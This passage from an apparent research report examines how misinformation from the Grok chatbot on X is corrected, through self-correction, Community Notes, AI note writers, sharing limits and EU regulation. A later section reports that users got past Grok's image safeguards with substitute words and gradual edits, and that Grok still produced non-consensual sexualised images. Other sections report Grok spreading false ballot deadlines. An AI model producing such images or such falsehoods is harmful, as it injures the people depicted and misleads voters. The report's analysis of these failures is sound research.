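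### A corrected belief is not a new skill

Someone who learns that one picture is fake may be no better at spotting the next. In the month-long study described earlier, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), when participants misjudged a news item, talking to the chatbot led them to change their answer 81% of the time. But participants' unaided accuracy on new items fell over the month, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

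The study provides stronger evidence that people didn't learn than that they lost an ability. The 15.3-point drop appeared right after conversations with the chatbot. At the beginning of the fourth week's session, before those conversations, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the study, and this difference may be due to chance. Fatigue or short-term reliance on the chatbot could explain why people did worse later in the session. The study also had no comparison group that judged the same news without a chatbot.

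Each new error would then need its own correction, even if the previous correction worked perfectly. The chatbot in this study was also unusually reliable because the researchers had removed the news items it got wrong.

### Who should issue the correction

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared a chatbot correcting its own mistake with another source correcting it. In their experiment, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then told them something false about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

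| Who corrected the mistake | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

Belief fell by about the same amount with each method, but people trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself. Several took the correction as a sign of honesty. The groups were small, so one method could still lower belief by almost a point more than another. Walter and Tukachinsky, with a much larger number of people, did find that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the error.

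Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction didn't damage Drew's credibility. Their evidence supports only the claim that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives, because they didn't measure trust before the mistake or include a group in which Drew made no mistake.

Users don't always benefit from still trusting a chatbot after it corrects itself. If Grok is right about 65% to 73% of the time on disputed posts, a user who still trusts it after one error may accept the next. The company that makes a chatbot has a commercial reason to prefer self-correction, but users need to know how reliable the chatbot is, and they might learn more from a separate list of its past mistakes.

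Drew could also correct itself at a planned point because the researchers knew which statement was false. On X, somebody first has to find the mistake. Finding it may not be enough, since Grok kept making errors about Netanyahu after fact-checkers had published corrections.

### Corrections that cite Grok

People also use Grok to correct each other. This might spare them some abuse, which could make them more willing to challenge false posts. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users had written themselves with 50 that cited or called on Grok. The corrections addressed false claims about elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 users who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used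 Grok.

The way Caramancion chose the corrections may explain much of the difference between 72% and zero. Each correction had to have received at least one reply. When a user had written the correction alone, that reply would normally come from another person, who might well be angry. The Grok group included posts that only asked Grok whether a claim was true, and Grok's own answer could count as the reply, so some of these posts may never have drawn a human response. Anyone annoyed by the verdict could also have attacked Grok's answer, but the study counted only attacks on the person who had asked for it.

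A fairer comparison would include only corrections that had received the same number of human replies. Even then, users who call on Grok may be more polite than others, or may ask questions instead of making accusations. The study also didn't measure whether anyone believed the corrections or whether Grok was right. If citing Grok does reduce abuse, it could protect people who post wrong verdicts as well as those who post correct ones.

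### How many people a correction reaches

Costello and colleagues debriefed every person the chatbot had tried to mislead, and did so within minutes. Participants had to read the debriefing, which answered the specific false claims they had seen. X is not known to have done anything as thorough in the cases traced earlier. A changed answer, an apology in a thread or a late Community Note misses many of the people who saw the error.

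Correcting an error in a private chat could come closer to the experiment, because the company has the transcript and could put the correction in the same conversation, where the user would see it on returning. To correct a public reply, the platform would have to find and notify the people who had seen it, and it would still miss those who saw only a screenshot.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

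share of the effect that remains = 1 − (share of misled people reached × share of the effect removed in them)

Suppose a wrong deadline misleads 1,000 people, and a correction reaches 20% of them and removes 70% of the effect in those it reaches. Then 86% of the effect remains (1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86). If the effect is the same size in each person, that is equivalent to 860 people still being misled, made up of the 800 the correction never reached and the equivalent of 60 more from continued influence among the other 200. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted how many people who saw a chatbot's error also saw its correction.

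Making the correction perfectly persuasive would lower the remaining effect from 86% to 80%. Doubling its reach instead would lower the effect to 72%. The table shows other combinations, including a correction as weak as the one in the warehouse story.

| Share of misled people reached | Effect left if the correction removes 17% | Effect left if it removes 70% | Effect left if it removes all |
|---|---|---|---|
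| 1% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99% |
| 20% | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% | 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 37% | 10% |

If a correction removes 70% of a false claim's effect on the people who see it, most of the remaining harm comes from misled people who never see the correction, unless it reaches more than about 77% of those misled. Few public corrections are likely to reach that many. By the earlier estimate, all of Grok's answers about the fake airport video combined had about 0.7% as many views as the video itself. Even if every answer had been correct and each view had completely convinced a different viewer of the video, more than 99% of the video's effect would have remained.

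The calculation favors corrections in two ways. It assumes that people who see a correction are as easy to persuade as those who don't, although people who go back to check may already have had doubts. It also ignores time, even though a correction can't help a voter who has already missed the real deadline. If a correction's effect halves after two weeks, the 86% rises to 93%.

A correction may also reach people second-hand. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a post about their conspiracy theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Grok 4 argued for the theory, belief in it rose by about 21 points on the 100-point scale,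 but the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by only 8.5 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

This suggests that people are more careful about what they post than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing a dubious theory could embarrass them. Vosoughi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Twitter users were more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. But retweeting a surprising story takes one tap, while these participants had to defend a theory in their own words, and none of them published anything.

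## Field studies of notes attached to false posts

A Community Note can reach more people than most corrections because X shows it to everyone who sees the post after the note is added. X also publishes the notes and their ratings, so researchers can measure what happens to a false post once a note appears. People repost the false post about half as often after that, but most of the reposting has usually already happened.

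### How a note becomes visible

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X's software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software then looks for the values that best explain all the ratings at once:

rating ≈ average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated notes in the past, without data on their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, these viewpoints correspond closely to the political left and right.

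For example, a note on a politician's false claim about a registration deadline gets a low helpfulness score if left-leaning contributors all rate it helpful and right-leaning ones all rate it unhelpful, because the scoring model attributes the split to their viewpoints. If both groups rate it helpful, viewpoints don't explain the ratings, and the score rises. X displays the note once its score reaches a threshold. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold was 0.40 at the time of data collection.

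Most proposed notes are never displayed. The software pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings, so a note effectively needs at least ten. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that more than half of undecided notes have fewer than ten. Other notes have plenty of ratings but support from only one political side. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one.

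A displayed note can still be wrong, though the risk seems small on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But X displayed the note that called a video of Netanyahu fake because of his ring.

### Reposts before and after a note

To measure a note's effect, researchers have to estimate how the post would have spread without it. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from about 40,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes. It is the revised version of the study whose repost trees appeared earlier. For each post that displayed a note, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of posts without a displayed note whose engagement had followed the same path until the note appeared.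 For example, if the post and its synthetic control each had 100 reposts in the hour before the note, and in a later hour the post had 40 and the control had 75, the estimated effect for that later hour is a 47% cut in reposts.

On average, reposts fell by 46.1% and views by 13.5% after the note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. The first version of the study put the drops after the note at 45.7% and 14.0%, so the revision hardly changed them. PNAS published *Correction for Slaughter et al., Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion* (2026) on 3 March.

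Chuai and colleagues found a larger drop in reposting, of 61.2%. They began with 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, of which 36,082 had displayed a note. They paired noted posts with posts that had none, matching them on traits such as topic, tone and the author's followers. They then compared how reposting changed in each group between the four hours before the note and the twelve hours after it. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that without notes, reposting would have changed at the same rate in both groups, and before the notes appeared, it nearly did.

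The 61.2% may be higher partly because the Giessen team's main estimate leaves out notes that took more than a day to appear. The team had repost counts for only the first 36 hours of each post, and the estimate used a full 12 hours of data after every note. They found that notes worked better the earlier they appeared. They also found that notes became more effective in the months after October 2022, and their sample runs a year later than the 2023 posts in the other study.

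The effect also depends on when researchers measure it. In the Giessen data, a note cut reposts by 36.3% in its first hour and by 67.4% in its twelfth. This may be because each prevented repost would have led to others.

X's published ranking code doesn't penalise posts for having a note, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the drop to users' own choices. Left-leaning and right-leaning users cut their reposts almost equally, by 62.5% and 62.6%. Past interaction with the author made more difference, with reposts falling by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among those who had. A note therefore does less to limit the spread of a false claim from someone with a loyal audience.

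Some authors delete a post once it has a public note. Researchers can estimate how many do so because of the note by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for public display. A note that scores 0.41 is probably much like one that scores 0.38, but only the first is public. Chuai and colleagues used this method and found that a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. According to beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, researchers from the University of Rochester and two other American universities made a similar comparison and found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with private ones.

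The first figure refers to odds and the second to probability, but that alone doesn't reconcile them. They would match only if authors deleted about half of the posts even without a public note. Both studies found a substantial effect on deletion, but its true size is uncertain. Deletion stops a post from spreading further, but it also removes the note, so people who return to check a claim they saw earlier will find nothing.

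### Why timing decides the total

A note can't undo reposts that people have already made. Its total effect is therefore

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note

Suppose a false post about a registration deadline would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note appears after the first 500. With a 46% cut in later reposts, the post gets 270 more instead of 500, for a total of 770, a 23% reduction overall. If the note appears after 900 reposts, the overall reduction is less than 5%.

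The same formula gives a rough estimate of how late notes really are.

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reposts after the note | 46.1% | 61.2% |
| Fewer reposts in total | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Implied share of reposts still to come | 25% | 24% |

The two teams disagree about how strong a note's effect is, but both sets of results imply that about three quarters of a post's reposts are made before the note appears. (The Giessen total covers 36 hours, and dividing one average by another gives only an approximate share.) *Needs More Ratings* cites earlier research that found notes appear after roughly 80% of a post's engagement.

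Even a note that stopped all further sharing would prevent only 25% of a post's reposts if it appeared when a quarter of them were still to come. A note with the ordinary 46% effect would prevent about 35% if it appeared when three quarters were still to come. In a simulation with their own data, Chuai and colleagues found that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. If every note had appeared after 24 hours, the reduction would have been too small to distinguish from zero. The median note actually appeared after 18.1 hours, while the average noted post got half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours.

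The average of 14.9% also gives every post the same weight. Noted posts averaged 1,792 reposts instead of a predicted 2,222, so notes reduced total reposts by 19%, more than the per-post average suggests.

However, both studies' totals cover only posts that displayed a note. In *Fact-check?*'s data for early 2026, posts that displayed a note had about a sixth of the likes on all posts for which somebody had written one. If reposts follow the same pattern, an 11.6% cut on posts with a displayed note reduces reposts across the whole group by about 2%, and most of the remaining reposts are of posts that never displayed a note.

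Views fell much less than reposts, but this is less of a problem because people who see the post after the note appears can also see the correction. If a 13.5% cut in later views lowered the total by 5.5%, about 41% of views were still to come when the note appeared. A note may therefore inform more people than it keeps from seeing the post.

### Grok usually answers first

The median wait for a helpful note is 21 hours, which gives people plenty of time to ask Grok about a post first. Bobek and colleagues found that someone had asked Grok before the note appeared on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note.

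Much of the delay comes after somebody has written a note. In the *Fact-check?* data, 45.5% of the posts that ever got a note already had one before the first question to Grok, and the median note came half an hour after that question. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that notes that reached a verdict took a median of about six hours to do so after someone wrote them. A false post gets half of its reposts in roughly the same time.

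### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can now run software that picks posts from a list supplied by X and proposes notes on them. Human contributors still rate the notes, which X labels as AI-written on the rating page. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

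Purnell evaluated the first seven months, up to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of the notes that people wrote. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI notes helpful and 68.5% of the human ones. AI notes also took less work from raters, who submitted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human note displayed.

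These comparisons favour the AI writers. People can submit notes that defend a post, but AI writers can't. X never displays these notes, which made up 17.6% of the human notes. Excluding them raises the share of human notes displayed from 8.9% to about 10.9%. AI writers also worked from lists of posts that users had already flagged, while people wrote about any post they liked, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam.

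Li and Bakker made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on some of the same posts. This time X displayed a larger share of the human notes (18.0%) than of the AI notes (13.1%).

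The AI's notes were at a disadvantage because they came later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and notes with few ratings get lower scores. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI's notes were also slightly more likely to pass the threshold, though that difference may be due to chance.

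The AI notes had a small advantage over the human notes. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Raters thought the AI notes cited better sources and used more neutral language. They were also more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. The AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where Grok's public replies often fail.

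AI writers have since become much more important. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own AI writer, Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, according to Miller and colleagues, who helped build it. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note written by a person. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

Questions to Grok now help start this process, because X treats "@grok is this true?" under a post as a sign that the post may need a note. Posts entered the largest list at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the smallest, which requires several explicit requests. If rating then takes another six hours, a typical note would appear about nine hours after the post. That is much sooner than 21 hours, but a typical noted post would already have received half of its reposts. Nobody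 has published an estimate of how much AI-written notes reduce the spread of false posts.

The growth also makes corrections depend more on one family of models. The Community Writer uses two versions of Grok, and Li and Bakker's system used Grok for its research. If Grok mistakes a false post for a true one, it may confirm the post in a public reply and also fail to write a note. Raters can reject bad notes, but this error leaves them no note to rate. Human contributors can still write their own, and in June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI note at all. Some contributors rely on Grok too. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of the human notes in their sample cited it.

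### Whether Grok reduced note writing

Contributors proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after X introduced Grok's public replies in March 2025. Renault and colleagues noticed the drop in their study of fact-checking requests, and Glauser reports that they suggested people may see the chatbot as an alternative to notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project participation in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below the projection.

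This suggests, but doesn't show, that Grok caused the drop. A projection from three months of data can't separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed afterwards. Those three months included the inauguration of a new US president, and political news may have drawn more notes than usual. Community Notes also had difficulty recruiting and keeping note authors, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), which lists Grok only as something that may affect participation.

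Other evidence doesn't settle the question either. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, after accounting for the posts' popularity and other characteristics. But every post in their data had at least one question to Grok, so they could not see what contributors would have done without it. Purnell found that people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no steady decline. That is evidence against Grok gradually replacing note writers, though participation could have dropped in the spring of 2025 and stayed at the lower level.

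Interruptions to Grok would better test whether users treat its replies as a substitute for notes. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. If requests for notes rise more among other users than among subscribers at those times, that would be good evidence that they do. The answer matters because so few people see Grok's replies that even a correct one is a poor replacement for a note.

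### Notes on an assistant's own replies

Contributors can write notes on replies as well as on original posts, so they could correct Grok's public errors this way, but they probably almost never succeed. Nobody has published a count of notes on Grok's replies, but of the 5,384 replies in *Fact-check?* that users had asked Grok about, only one had a displayed note. Researchers could count the notes on Grok's replies directly from X's data, which list the post each note belongs to, by matching those posts with Grok's account.

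A typical reply from Grok has too few readers for the system to work well. If one viewer in 20 rated the note, a note on a reply with 44 impressions would get about two ratings, well short of ten. Contributors can also find notes outside the thread, but they have little reason to spend time on a reply that hardly anyone will see again. Most of Grok's replies also get no reposts, so a note could help only by changing what the remaining readers believe.

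The system has a bigger problem with errors that a chatbot repeats across many replies. Suppose Grok gives the same wrong registration deadline in 1,000 replies. A note on one leaves the other 999 uncorrected. X can show a single note on many posts that contain the same picture, but Grok words its answers differently each time. At Purnell's rate of 304 ratings for every AI-written note displayed, correcting all 1,000 replies would take about 304,000 ratings, or 18% of all the ratings that AI notes received in seven months. If Grok gave the same answer in a private chat, there would be no post to attach a note to.

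If Grok's error comes from a false post, a note on that post can help with all the replies at once, because Grok may find the note and change its later answers, as it often did with the airport video. This doesn't work when the error starts with Grok. A voter who asks for the deadline isn't replying to anyone's false claim, so there is no other post to correct. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing notes by precedent, which might help with recurring errors, but somebody would still have to recognise that hundreds of differently worded replies contain the same mistake.

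Notes also can't undo the damage when Grok calls a true post false. In the *Fact-check?* sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts that people had questioned, and X displayed none of them. X says it plans to allow such notes eventually. Until then, a note defending the post has to go on Grok's reply, where people who saw only the original post won't see it.

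## Limits on where answers appear and how they are passed on

Community Notes correct posts one at a time, after people have begun to share them. A platform can also limit who sees a chatbot's answers, how easily people share them, which questions the chatbot answers and which sources it uses. Researchers have tested several of these controls on posts that people wrote, but hardly any on a chatbot's answers.

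### Fewer readers for each answer

The most direct way to limit a wrong reply's audience is to answer privately unless the person asking chooses to publish the answer. X and Threads both offer private answers, but neither has published a trial comparing them with public ones. If, as assumed earlier, 10% of Grok's English replies are wrong and those replies are as popular as the rest, private answers would prevent 21 million exposures to wrong answers a week, but also 189 million to correct ones.

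The effect of making answers private depends on what readers already know. Grok is probably right about disputed posts 65% to 73% of the time, so the change would hurt readers who are right 60% of the time and help those who are right 80% of the time. A platform could make answers private only where the assistant does badly, such as on new videos from a war.

Outsiders also can't check private answers. DFRLab could show that Grok contradicted itself about the airport video only because its replies were public. Likewise, a bystander who knows the right registration deadline can correct a chatbot's mistake only if they can see it. Private answers can still become public, as happened in 2024 when copies of Grok's false ballot deadlines circulated.

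Research on fake sexual images offers an argument for private answers. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people who wanted such an image once had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, one public request does all of this. If chatbots answered privately by default, users would again have to post the result themselves, which would give them a chance to check it first.

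Muting reduces exposure only for the people who do it, and they are probably the least likely to believe the assistant. Many people want the option, though. During the Threads test, complaints about being unable to block Meta AI became the app's top trend, according to MediaPost's *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users*. Letting users hide the assistant's replies under their own posts could do harm, because the author of a false post could hide a correction.

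Since a few replies get most of the impressions, a platform could also stop recommending a reply once it passes, say, 10,000 impressions, until someone has checked it. In the sample from Mei and colleagues, at most 1.5% of Grok's replies can have reached that number. At 1.4 million English replies a week, that is no more than 21,000 to check, or 3,000 a day. The pause would also hold back correct replies, and each wrong one would already have had 10,000 impressions.

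### After X restricted Grok's images

The closest thing to a natural experiment involves abusive pictures rather than false claims. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok, and many people on X used it to undress or sexualise real people in pictures. On 14 January 2026 X announced that it had removed the Grok account's ability to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It said it would also stop users from generating such images where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers.

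The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days during the weeks before these limits. That would be about 65% of the 4.6 million images it made in those days.

To study the period afterwards, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok made an image in 51,477 of them. A language model flagged 2,643 as cases where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent and Grok complied. Human checks lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations the model could analyse.

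The 65% and 3% figures count different things, so the difference between them does not reliably measure a fall. The campaign group counted any realistic sexualised image, including images of people in swimwear, without looking at the request behind it. The later study required evidence of an abusive request. Its 3% figure may also be somewhat low, because the images in 1,436 conversations were no longer available, possibly removed by X or the users. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the share would be 5.7%.

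The proportion of images that were abusive also can't measure the effect of the restriction to paying subscribers. If the restriction cut harmless and abusive images by 90% each, that proportion would stay the same. A better test would have tracked the daily number of abusive images, and how often Grok refused to make them, from before January until after the restriction took effect.

The later data do show that the abuse continued. The 1,500 conversations come to about 40 a day in a sample of roughly 55,000 a day. If the sample was random and Grok was still answering at least as often as in autumn 2025, the actual total was at least 150 a day.

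Users mostly got these images through gradual edits. About 60% of the abusive conversations involved making someone's clothing more revealing. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which found that users got past the safeguards with substitute words. Plain requests sometimes worked too. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the people in them had not consented.

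People might evade limits on factual questions less often, because someone who wants to know a registration deadline has no reason to disguise the question. Someone trying to get a false answer to screenshot does have a reason.

### Fewer copies of the same mistake

When many people get the same wrong answer separately, limiting each answer's audience does little. The platform has to change the answer itself.

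One way to limit the harm is to send people to an authoritative page. After election officials complained about the false ballot deadlines in 2024, X had Grok direct people with questions about US elections to Vote.gov, a government website. People can then find the right date there even if Grok gets it wrong. The benefit depends on how many people open the page, and X has published no figures on that. Some questions also have no such page. In the minutes after someone posted the airport video, no official page could have settled whether it was real.

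The assistant can also decline to answer, and NewsGuard's tests give some idea of the trade-off. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots went from declining 31% of its questions to declining none. The rate at which they repeated false claims rose by 17 percentage points, and the rate at which they debunked them rose by 14, to 65%. But the claims and the models had also changed, so the end of refusals may explain only part of these increases.

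Hedging is a milder option, in which the assistant replies that it can't verify the claim. The changes in trust that He and colleagues measured allow a rough comparison between hedging and giving a verdict. What matters is the gap between people's trust in true headlines and their trust in false ones. A right verdict widens the gap and a wrong one narrows it. If half the headlines are true and the chatbot is equally accurate on both kinds,

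change in the gap = accuracy × gain from right verdicts − (1 − accuracy) × loss from wrong verdicts

| | Gain from right verdicts | Loss from wrong verdicts | Change after "unverifiable" | Accuracy at which a verdict matches hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.71 | 1.41 | −0.14 | 41% |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 1.29 | +0.85 | 66% |

In the first experiment, hedging lowered trust in true headlines more than in false ones, so even a mediocre chatbot would have done better by giving a verdict. In the second, hedging helped, and a chatbot would have had to be right about two thirds of the time for its verdicts to do better than hedging. Grok's estimated accuracy on disputed posts is well above the level needed in the first experiment and close to the level needed in the second. Hedging on everything would therefore withhold many useful verdicts, but it could be the better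 choice for breaking news, where Grok is probably less accurate. The comparison is rough because the headlines that the chatbots called unverifiable may have differed from the others.

These limits don't help people who have already received a wrong answer. To withdraw an answer everywhere, the company would have to search its records for replies about the same claim, pick out the wrong ones, correct them and notify everyone who had asked. In July 2025 xAI removed posts in which Grok had praised Hitler, but deleting a reply doesn't correct the error for people who have already read it.

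Facebook came closer to a real recall in April 2020. It announced that after removing a post containing harmful falsehoods about COVID-19, it would show people who had liked, commented on or reacted to the post a message linking to the World Health Organization's advice. The plan left out people who had only read the post.

A chatbot's owner is better placed to send corrections than Facebook was, because it has a record of who asked each question. Suppose 440 people got the wrong deadline, half of them open a correction sent to them, and it removes 70% of the effect in those who do. The remaining effect is equivalent to 286 misled people, compared with 378 if a public correction reaches 20% of them. No company appears to have published a trial of sending corrections directly to the people who asked.

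### Slower sharing

The field evidence is much better for prompts that make people think before they share, though it all comes from posts written by people. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) sent 5,379 Twitter users a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. These users had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. Afterwards, they shared news from somewhat more reliable sources.

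The effect looks small at scale. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, an advertisement reminding them to think about accuracy reduced the probability of sharing misinformation again in the next hour by 2.6%.

Prompts attached to a particular post seem to work better. In 2021 TikTok reported a 24% drop in shares when it warned viewers that a video contained unverified content and asked whether they were sure they wanted to share it. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter began showing people who tapped the retweet button a box for adding their own comment. Twitter reported that retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20%.

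Twitter's prompt appeared on true and false posts alike. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, found that it reduced the sharing of left-wing news outlets more than that of right-wing ones.

How much a prompt would reduce the spread of a chatbot's wrong reply depends on how close the reproduction number, R, is to 1. The table shows the expected total exposures for a reply with 44 initial impressions if a prompt reduces every round of sharing by the same percentage.

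| Reduction in sharing | Total if R was 0.5 | Total if R was 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 440 |
| 2.6% | 86 | 357 |
| 20% | 73 | 157 |
| 24% | 71 | 139 |

Prompts on the repost button would help most with the few wrong replies that are already spreading. About 95% of Grok's replies get no reposts, so a prompt would change nothing for most of them. Prompts also wouldn't stop people from posting screenshots.

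WhatsApp limited forwarding instead. From April 2020, users could forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had gone through five or more forwards. The company reported a 70% drop in these highly forwarded messages, but it didn't separate true messages from false ones or use a control group.

An earlier limit of five chats at a time had looked less promising in simulations. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) modelled it using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed false messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones.

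On X, a limit on long chains would probably do less, because so much sharing comes directly from the original post. For the false posts that Slaughter and colleagues tracked, even a ban on reposts of other reposts would probably have left about 70% of all reposts.

Stronger limits can leave people less informed. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw no reshared posts in their feeds. They saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but they also knew less about current events. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

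Labels are the only control on sharing that could still appear in a screenshot of an answer. The platform would have to print them inside the reply, and people could still crop them out. Warnings that fact-checkers have rated a claim false work fairly well. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) report that across 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans, these warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. But a screenshot can include such a warning only if someone found the error before the user took the screenshot.

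A label that says a text is AI-written can appear from the start, but it may have little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by a chatbot. Telling people that AI wrote the arguments did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were, how accurate people thought they were, or how willing people were to share them.

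Printing a short link to the current version of the answer might be more useful. If the company later corrected the answer, anyone who followed the link from an old screenshot would see the correction. The idea still needs a trial, and many people would never follow the link.

### Fewer errors in the chatbot's sources

xAI has described a feedback loop in its own product. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Soon afterwards, some people who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname got "MechaHitler" or something similar. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found posts about the earlier episode. The company then changed Grok's instructions so that it would not rely on the web or X for questions about itself. It published no count of the errors before and after the change, and questions about Grok's identity are a much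 easier category to fence off than questions about the news.

A broader rule would exclude everything the assistant has posted from its sources. According to xAI's 2025 API documentation, searches of X left out posts from Grok's own account by default so that the model would not cite itself, but developers could include them. Researchers could use this setting to ask the same questions with and without Grok's earlier replies among its sources and count how often an old error returned.

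Excluding one account doesn't exclude other people's screenshots or paraphrases of its posts. It also does little about errors that come from elsewhere. In Liu's experiment, replacing the models' own articles with outside material made only a small difference, because the outside sources contained the false claim too. Excluding the assistant's posts should help more when the assistant invented the error.

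A platform could go further and exclude all unverified posts, but the assistant would miss eyewitness accounts, which may be the only information available in the first minutes after an event. X would also need a new way to decide which posts count as verified, since people can buy its check marks. Bos and Bosi suggest focusing controls on the most central points in a network. On X, that could mean checking the posts with the largest audiences before Grok uses them as evidence. They derived this advice from equations, and no platform has reported testing it.

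Relying on established news outlets would not solve the problem either. Grok cited CNN and CBS News when it wrongly called the video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv real.

### What the law requires before launch

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. They must also do so before adding functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to freedom of information and to elections, so they could cover a chatbot that gives voters false deadlines. The act does not require every answer to be correct.

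On 26 January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The case also covers whether X should have sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before launching Grok's functions, according to the announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The announcement concentrates on sexualised images and other illegal content, not on factual errors.

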